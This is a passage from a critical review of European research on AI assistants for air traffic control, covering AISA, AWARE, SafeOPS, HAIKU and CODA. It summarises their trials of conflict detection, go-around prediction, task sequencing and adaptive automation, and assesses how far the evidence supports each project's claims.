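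Anyone who knows the job can read and check a rule like this, so this part of the system needs no second model to explain it. Machine-learning modules make predictions that are harder to write as rules, including predictions of conflicts. The graph also provides a partial check on these predictions. Tomislav Radišić of the University of Zagreb explains in CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* that if a tool warns of a conflict between two aircraft, the facts in the graph may show that there is none.

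The team used EUROCONTROL's ESCAPE Light simulator at Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation service, to compare the machine's situational awareness with that of controllers. Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness*, report that 20 licensed en-route controllers completed 120 exercises. After a training run and a light one, each controller worked through four scenarios with a planted event. In one, an aircraft flew through its assigned altitude. In another, the pseudo-pilots ignored the first instruction to change speed, and in a third, the first instruction to descend. In the fourth, military areas opened and closed, so controllers had to reroute traffic or could offer shortcuts.

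The researchers then looked for lapses by controllers using five indicators, such as whether a controller reacted to a pilot's non-compliance or transferred an aircraft to the next sector on time. They compared these with what nine of the system's monitoring tasks could detect, and concluded that the tasks could detect every lapse.

The word "comparable" in the paper's title overstates the result. The team based the five indicators on the nine tasks, and a rule that compares actual speed with assigned speed will find an aircraft flying at the wrong speed. The controllers were also using an unfamiliar simulator, without some of Skyguide's usual alerts and again without a planner, which probably made lapses more likely. The comparison shows that simple rules can catch things that busy controllers miss, but not that the system understands traffic as well as controllers do.

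CORDIS gives the project's final figures. The team automated 46 of the 57 selected tasks, or 81 per cent, most of them monitoring tasks. The system took about five seconds to process one picture of the traffic, close to the refresh interval of a controller's screen. The conflict-detection module was 70 per cent accurate. That is low for the most safety-critical task, and the figure does not separate missed conflicts from false warnings.

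In *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System*, Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues (2022) describe the system as a proof of concept that did not yet work in real time. They also found that its checks on incoming data would catch only some errors. The system is built on rules, and even a valid rule gives a wrong answer when applied to a wrong altitude.

Controllers judged their own awareness more critically when they knew what the machine had registered. They might have become more realistic about what they had missed, or simply less confident. They wanted active warnings only for urgent matters, with everything else available in the background.

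AISA's system could compare an aircraft with its clearance, but had no access to what the controller intended to do next. It might therefore warn of a problem that the controller already planned to solve in two minutes' time. The SESAR Joint Undertaking funded a successor, AWARE, from June 2024 to November 2026 to address this. According to CORDIS, AWARE's assistant is meant to take account of controllers' intent and goals.

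AWARE's conflict tool uses a conventional algorithm rather than machine learning. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool looks 15 minutes ahead and supplies the AI assistant with solutions and the reasons for them. It records whether each aircraft will be climbing, cruising or descending at the closest point, so that it can avoid proposing a climb for a descending flight. It also tests each solution as if the aircraft turned at once, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and counts the solution as conflict-free only if all three versions are clear.

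The tool can either advise the controller or carry out the solution itself after a notice period, initially 30 seconds. Pérez-Castán and colleagues say that the controller must accept or reject the solution, but also that the system acts autonomously once the period ends. This leaves an important question about what happens if a busy controller does neither. They leave the feasibility of both modes, and the acceptable rates of false and missed alerts, to further work. The paper contributes a more explainable design, but the claim that a machine can infer a controller's intent still needs testing with controllers.

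### SafeOPS: what a false alert costs

In a go-around, an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. It is a standard manoeuvre, but on a runway that handles both arrivals and departures, the climbing aircraft may catch up with one that has just taken off. Pilots prioritise flying the aircraft over reporting to the controller, so the controller may have little time to separate the two aircraft.

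The SafeOPS team trained a model to predict go-arounds from surveillance data, weather reports and recent traffic at the airport. Its inputs include the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and distance from the runway centreline. The model makes predictions at set distances from the runway, and the team intended to mark the aircraft on the radar screen if a go-around was likely enough.

In *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (2023), Beller, Özer and colleagues asked five tower controllers what they would do with such an alert. The simulation showed two aircraft on a simple mock radar screen, one arriving at Munich and the other waiting to depart in front of it. The researchers scripted the alerts instead of running the model.

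| Distance from runway at alert | If the aircraft does go around | If it would have landed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | Too late to change the plan | It lands as normal |
| 4 nautical miles | The controller holds the departure on the runway and orders the go-around. This takes four actions instead of six. | The controller orders an unnecessary go-around. This takes four actions instead of three. |
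| 6 nautical miles | The controller keeps the departure off the runway, which takes five actions instead of six. The departure misses its gap. | The aircraft lands, but the departure misses its gap |

Without an alert, the two aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other while less than 300 metres apart in height, below the required separation. With a correct alert at four or six miles, they stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically whenever they were close horizontally. False alerts did not reduce separation at any distance. They reduced capacity because a landing or a departure gap was lost, and at four miles they also added work.

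The project's fuller account, *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022), also covers aspects of safety other than separation. The team applied EUROCONTROL's Accident Incident Model, which breaks accidents down into the events that lead to them, and found some possible drawbacks that they considered highly unlikely. A controller might trust a prediction too much, or cancel a take-off that had already begun, which could send the aircraft off the runway.

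The four-mile tactic also makes false alerts hard to recognise. Because the controller orders the go-around, the aircraft goes around whether or not the prediction was right. An airport using the tool this way could not work out the tool's error rate just by counting how many alerts were followed by a go-around.

That error rate decides whether the tool is worth having. Go-arounds are so rare that even a predictor that looks accurate can give mostly false alerts. For example, if 1,850 of 600,000 approaches end in a go-around, a tool that detects half of them gives 925 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 598,150 landings, it gives about 5,980 false alerts. With these made-up detection and false-alert rates, only 13 per cent of alerts are right.

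The real prototype did much better on this measure. The SafeOPS data covered 604,756 approaches and 1,883 go-arounds at two airports, close to the numbers in the illustration. At Munich, between 87 and 91 per cent of alerts at two, four and six miles were correct, and Beller and colleagues expect one false alert for every six or seven correct ones. The model achieved this by rarely issuing alerts, and it detected only 34 per cent of go-arounds at two miles, 21 per cent at four and 8 per cent at six. Controllers therefore could not treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the aircraft would land.

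The percentages also seem to come from few cases. They are consistent with a test set of 129 Munich go-arounds, a fifth of the total. If so, the 91 per cent at six miles means that ten out of 11 alerts were correct. At the other airport, 78 per cent of the six-mile alerts were correct.

In the 2022 account, Beller and colleagues weighted the change in workload by how often alerts were right. At four miles, a correct alert saves two actions and a false one adds one, so if 87 per cent of alerts are correct, the average alert saves 1.61 actions. If only 13 per cent are correct, as in the illustration, the average alert would add about 0.6 actions. The same tool could therefore help or hinder controllers, depending on where its designers set the threshold.

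SafeOPS's final summary calls the loss of capacity from false alerts negligible compared with the expected overall gain. The simulation does not support this, because correct alerts never increased capacity in it, and the 2023 paper does not settle whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The controllers also knew in advance whether a go-around was coming. All the scenarios assumed dense traffic and poor visibility, which the controllers said Munich has only 20 to 25 per cent of the time. A follow-up paper, *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024), used automated simulation to assess the risk more widely, because so few trials with controllers had been possible.

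### The white paper of December 2022

As their funding ended, the MAHALO, TAPAS, ARTIMATION, AISA and SafeOPS teams published a joint white paper. They concluded that trust matters more than explanation in live control and that level 3 automation is feasible without harm to safety, but both conclusions go beyond the trial results.

The first has some support. TAPAS's participants said much the same, flow managers trust CASA, and more informative displays made no consistent difference in MAHALO. But the TAPAS evidence consists of opinions, gathered through questionnaires, debriefings and observation, from experts who could judge most solutions themselves. The AISA and SafeOPS trials did not compare explained with unexplained output. A safer conclusion is that experienced controllers rarely want more explanation while resolving a conflict.

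Controllers in TAPAS also accepted solutions they disagreed with. This was harmless when the solutions worked, but none of the three projects measured whether trust made people slower to catch a bad solution.

The conclusion about level 3 is harder to defend. Of these three projects, only TAPAS let a system carry out its own decisions in a trial with controllers, and its researchers wanted further study before anyone accepted this in conflict resolution. AISA's system monitored traffic, and SafeOPS's controllers made every decision themselves. Level 3 looks more plausible in flow management, where people plan for the next day and have time to correct the plan.

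The successful takeovers in TAPAS are encouraging, but there were too few to establish safety. If controllers caught 30 malfunctions out of 30, for instance, the true rate of missed malfunctions could still be as high as 10 per cent, by a statistical rule of thumb. The participants had also practised controlling traffic by hand throughout their careers. A fair test of level 3 would present unexpected failures in heavy traffic to controllers who had mostly monitored for months.

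## Studies of humans and AI working as a team: HAIKU and CODA

In the projects from 2020 to 2022, the AI mostly advised controllers or monitored traffic alongside them. The HAIKU and CODA teams studied how people and AI could share the work. HAIKU's researchers developed a method for finding human-factors problems in the design of human-AI teams and used it on an assistant for tower controllers. CODA's researchers reported that controllers were more vigilant and less stressed when they could hand flights over to an AI. However, only four controllers took part, and a controller at another console played the AI.

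### The work of EUROCONTROL's staff

EUROCONTROL was a partner in both projects, but its staff's work is much easier to identify in HAIKU. Barry Kirwan of the EUROCONTROL Innovation Hub led the paper on HAIKU's assessment method, written with colleagues from Deep Blue and the Spanish tower operator Skyway. He alone wrote the two papers on safety culture that CORDIS lists among HAIKU's publications.

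EUROCONTROL's clearest contribution to CODA was its ESCAPE Light simulator, which AISA's team had also used. According to CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025), EUROCONTROL also developed BADA, the performance model that determines how fast the simulated aircraft fly. Other partners wrote that document, and EUROCONTROL reviewed it. CODA's results presentation and the two papers discussed below have no EUROCONTROL authors.

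### HAIKU's use cases

Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describe four of HAIKU's use cases:

- an assistant for a single pilot dealing with an emergency;
- an assistant for a flight crew who unexpectedly have to divert to another airport;
- an assistant that helps tower controllers decide the order of landings and take-offs;
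- an AI that manages drones and air taxis over a city.

The researchers chose cases with different degrees of AI autonomy, which they describe using the levels in EASA's guidance on AI. They interpret these levels as follows.

| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Supports people with machine learning, as some tools already do |
| 1B | Assists with thinking tasks, like advanced automation |
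| 2A | Completes tasks when the operator asks |
| 2B | Takes the initiative, carries out tasks and negotiates with people |
| 3A | Runs the operation while a human oversees it and can intervene |
| 3B | Runs the operation with no possibility of human intervention |

The tower assistant, ISA (Intelligent Sequence Assistant), seems closest to level 1B. It calculates the order in which aircraft should use a single runway and displays it as numbers on the electronic strips that controllers use to track flights. Suppose one aircraft is due to land, a second to take off and a third to land. If the third approaches faster than expected, there may no longer be time for the take-off. ISA then moves the third aircraft into second place and marks the change with arrows. The controller can open an explanation, which here would be that the take-off window is too short.

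### Assessing the tower assistant

A human-factors specialist leads the assessment. The rest of the team consists of the design's owner, one or more AI developers, and controllers or pilots who have tried the tool in a simulation or mock-up.

The team first works through 160 questions in nine areas. Most of the framework comes from SESAR's existing process for assessing human performance. HAIKU's researchers added questions on matters such as trust, explainability and AI failure, and used EASA's levels to help judge how much autonomy to prepare for. Satisfying the questions does not mean that a design has EASA's approval.

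For each question, the team decides whether the design meets the requirement, the requirement is irrelevant, or it is too early to tell. If none of these applies, the design has to change.

| Question, in brief | Answer | The team's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the display show everything needed without clutter? | Yes | Users were unclear about the purpose of some levels of explanation |
| Can the user tell when a problem is resolved? | Yes | Some participants in the first trial missed the arrows, which may need to be more visible |
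| Do the displays follow guidance on colour and similar matters? | Yes and no | The team still had to test the contrast and brightness of ISA's magenta |
| Has anyone assessed fatigue from sustained use? | Not applicable | The tool requires no sustained performance |

Next, the team draws a diagram of what the human and the AI each calculate and do as a situation develops. The diagram shows where one has information that the other lacks. The team then uses it to consider what could go wrong with procedures, equipment, the surroundings and the people involved.

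For ISA, the team considered a broken connection between the software and the display. ISA might calculate a new sequence while the controller still saw the old one, so the display has to show whether the connection is working. In another scenario, a flying school started operations without notice. Its aircraft would have no automatic strips, so the team concluded that ISA needed a way to fit manually created strips into the sequence. They also recommended adding a short briefing on ISA to the checklist that controllers use at handover.

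Each analysis usually takes one to five days, plus preparation. By the time of the paper, the researchers had applied the method to ISA and one cockpit assistant. Kirwan and colleagues report that the method led to design changes that developers and users welcomed.

### What the questions can establish

The method is useful for finding problems while they are still easy to fix. A review team does not need a large experiment to see that it is a serious problem if a controller cannot tell whether ISA has lost its connection.

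The answers are less useful as evidence that a design is safe, for reasons that a count of satisfied requirements would not show. The team answered "yes" when asked whether users could tell that a problem was resolved, even though some participants had missed the arrows. They also ruled out the question about fatigue, which is surprising for a tool that tower controllers might use throughout a shift. One comment on whether ISA is user-friendly refers to pilots, although its users are controllers.

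The review team also includes the people who own and build the design, who have reasons to want it to pass. If a second team answered the same questions independently, the comparison would show how much the result depends on who does the review. Even if the teams agreed, researchers would still need simulations to find out how often controllers miss a change of sequence and whether ISA's explanations help them spot a bad one.

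HAIKU had two rounds of validation, and the ISA assessment came between them. According to CORDIS, the second round covered the finalised concept for each use case. The published assessment is therefore evidence about ISA's design and does not measure how well controllers performed with the finished tool.

### How CODA predicts that a controller will need help

CODA's system is meant to act before the controller becomes overloaded. It estimates what the controller will have to do over the next five minutes and predicts how this will affect their mental state. It may then suggest giving some of the work to an AI, which the project did not develop.

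The task predictor uses the flight plans and the tasks the controller has already done. For each flight, it calculates the probability of each kind of task in the next five minutes.

A second model, described in *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller’s Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026), predicts workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. Workload is defined as the mental resources the traffic requires, divided by those the controller has available, with both measured in equivalent flights. An aircraft can add more to demand than one flying straight and level if it is climbing, descending, leaving the usual routes or likely to cross another aircraft's path.

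The model sets available resources at 1.3 times the sector's peak capacity threshold and keeps them there for ten minutes. If the threshold is 20 flights, the controller starts with resources for 26. Traffic equivalent to 20 flights then gives a workload of 20/26, or 0.77. If fatigue later reduces resources to 19, the same traffic gives a workload of 1.05, which the model classes as high because demand exceeds resources.

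In the model, stress at first raises available resources by 20 to 40 per cent, depending on the cause of the stress, because people under pressure put in extra effort. Fatigue then sets in faster. Quiet periods allow some recovery, and the model treats vigilance as low whenever fatigue is medium or high.

The controller also wears an EEG headset, as in ARTIMATION's experiment, and sensors for pulse and skin conductance. These give an estimate of the controller's current state to go with the predictions.

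### When CODA takes over, and how it explains itself

Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, set out how these estimates should lead to action. The system scores traffic, task load and the controller's need for support from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now and in the near future. It takes a weighted average of the present and predicted scores for each. If traffic is medium now but about to become high, equal weights give 2.5. The highest of the three averages determines which mode the system should be in:

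- *Manual*: the assistant monitors the situation and informs the controller.
- *Proactive-Light*: the assistant offers to take over a task, and the controller must approve.
- *Proactive-Strong*: the assistant takes over a task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto this and can take the task back.

The score must stay above a threshold for a minimum time before the system moves up a mode, and fall below a lower threshold before it moves down. This stops the system from switching back and forth.

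The system can explain why it stepped in by showing which score crossed the threshold. The researchers also used a decision tree to reduce the 729 possible combinations of scores to a few short rules. A controller might read that automation has increased because traffic is complex or soon will be. CODA's explanations take much less time to read than those in MAHALO and ARTIMATION because they cover why the controller is getting help rather than why a particular solution makes sense.

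The system can enter Proactive-Strong only when it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. But this estimate does not have to show that the controller is struggling, because heavy traffic alone can push the score over the threshold. To find out whether the brain measurements are worth having, researchers would need to compare CODA with a version that responds only to traffic and task load.

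Veyrié and colleagues restrict the assistant to non-critical work, such as changing transponder codes and preparing to hand a flight to the next sector. It may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep aircraft apart. Any flight in a suspected conflict stays with the controller. Veyrié and colleagues also caution against treating CODA as a mature example of EASA's level 2B, at which people and AI can redistribute tasks as they work.

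### The simulation of March 2025

CODA's final trial tested handing whole flights over from the controller to the AI. According to Bonelli, four controllers from IFATCA took part in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. On ESCAPE, they worked traffic that gradually increased, gradually decreased or had two sudden peaks. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each handover. At the higher level, the system assigned flights to the AI automatically, and the controller could take them back. Yellow circles marked the AI's flights on the radar display.

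According to CODA's platform description, the system was to propose a handover two to five minutes before the flight entered the sector. A controller at a second console, with a copy of the CODA screen, would then handle the flight as if they were the AI. This method, called a "Wizard of Oz" test, lets researchers study how people would use a system that does not yet exist.

Extracting live data made the ESCAPE Light simulator unstable, so the team did not connect CODA's software to it. Instead, they built a tablet app for recording the controller's tasks and put the CODA display on a separate screen. They also planned to run the task predictor beforehand to choose which flights to offer the AI. The trial could therefore test the idea of a handover, but not whether the whole system works automatically in real time.

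Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and no significant change in mental workload. He attributes the workload result to the time controllers needed to learn the system and to their having to monitor the AI's flights. CODA maintained safety in normal conditions and reduced conflicts at peak traffic. It slightly improved operational efficiency but did not measurably improve cost efficiency or throughput.

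CODA's announcement of its final report lists workload among the improvements, but the presentation reports no significant change in workload. The presentation's finding is more specific and safer to use.

### Can four controllers support these results?

A study of four controllers can show that a procedure is workable and reveal problems with a display, but it cannot show how controllers in general would respond. If the system had no effect, and each controller was equally likely to do a little better or a little worse with it, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight. A standard rank test comparing each controller with and without the system could therefore never reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, however large the improvement. Extra runs with the same four controllers mostly add information about those four.

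The sample is also too small to show that workload stayed the same. A real increase or decrease could easily have gone undetected.

Conflicts may have fallen simply because a second qualified controller was handling some of the traffic. A fair comparison would give a second controller the same number of flights without using CODA to choose them. If conflicts fell just as much, the benefit would come from the extra person. The trial also could not show how controllers would cope with a real AI's mistakes.

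The researchers found no throughput gain in the trial, but this is weak evidence about CODA's potential because they decided in advance how much traffic to simulate. Bonelli expects that CODA will probably allow more capacity. Veyrié and colleagues are more cautious, calling the trial's results preliminary and saying their own work does not demonstrate a capacity gain.

The measurements of stress and vigilance are also in doubt. In November 2024, CODA's researchers used ESCAPE Light to calibrate the mental-state model, and Cañas and colleagues report results for three controllers. In the scenario with rising traffic, the controllers' own workload ratings closely followed the number of aircraft (a correlation of 0.95). The EEG scores for stress and vigilance showed no consistent pattern across the controllers. The researchers concluded that EEG alone varied too much between people to calibrate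 a general model, a problem that also appeared in ARTIMATION's data.

The model's predictions of workload and fatigue fitted reasonably well, but the researchers tested it partly on the same sessions they had used to set it up. Its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate, though this is hard to assess because the paper says in one place that stress should rise in both scenarios and in another that it should not change in either.

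Bonelli, by contrast, reports that EEG assessed all four states reliably in real time. Both accounts could be right if adjusting the sensors to each person solved the problem, as the team planned to do with the November data. But two of the trial's main claims, better vigilance and lower stress, concern the states that the earlier exercise had most trouble with. The team would need to show that the adjusted scores track stress and vigilance in new sessions before using them as evidence that CODA helps.

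### The Human Machine Performance Envelope

A human performance envelope is the range of conditions within which a person performs acceptably. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (2026), a study with professional controllers, describes it as still mainly a theoretical concept. CODA's researchers extended the concept to a person working with a machine. CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out* explains that their envelope sets acceptable limits using workload, stress, vigilance and mental fatigue, and that the accompanying index also covers the controller's behaviour and interaction with the system.

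The index has three parts:

- physiological measures of the controller's mental state;
- questionnaires on matters such as trust, acceptance, explainability and situation awareness;
- simulator records of aircraft paths, safety and the number of instructions given.

Combining the three measures makes sense because a controller might feel relaxed and trust the AI while missing a conflict, which would show up in the simulator records. But a single score could hide the missed conflict if high trust made up for poor safety. Researchers using the index should therefore report the measures separately and set a minimum safety score that the other scores can't offset.

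Bonelli concludes that the envelope was a strong indicator of how well controllers and the AI worked together, but four controllers are too few to establish this. The reasoning may also be circular. The index already includes the controllers' opinions of the system and the results of their work, so if it rises when these improve, that only confirms that the calculation works.

To validate the index, researchers would have to fix its formula and limits in advance, then test it on new controllers against a measure that is not part of the index. For example, independent observers could rate the teamwork without seeing the scores, or researchers could introduce AI errors and check whether low scores predict which controllers miss them. Some sessions would also have to be hard enough for performance to break down, because the trial could not otherwise show where the limits of the envelope lie.
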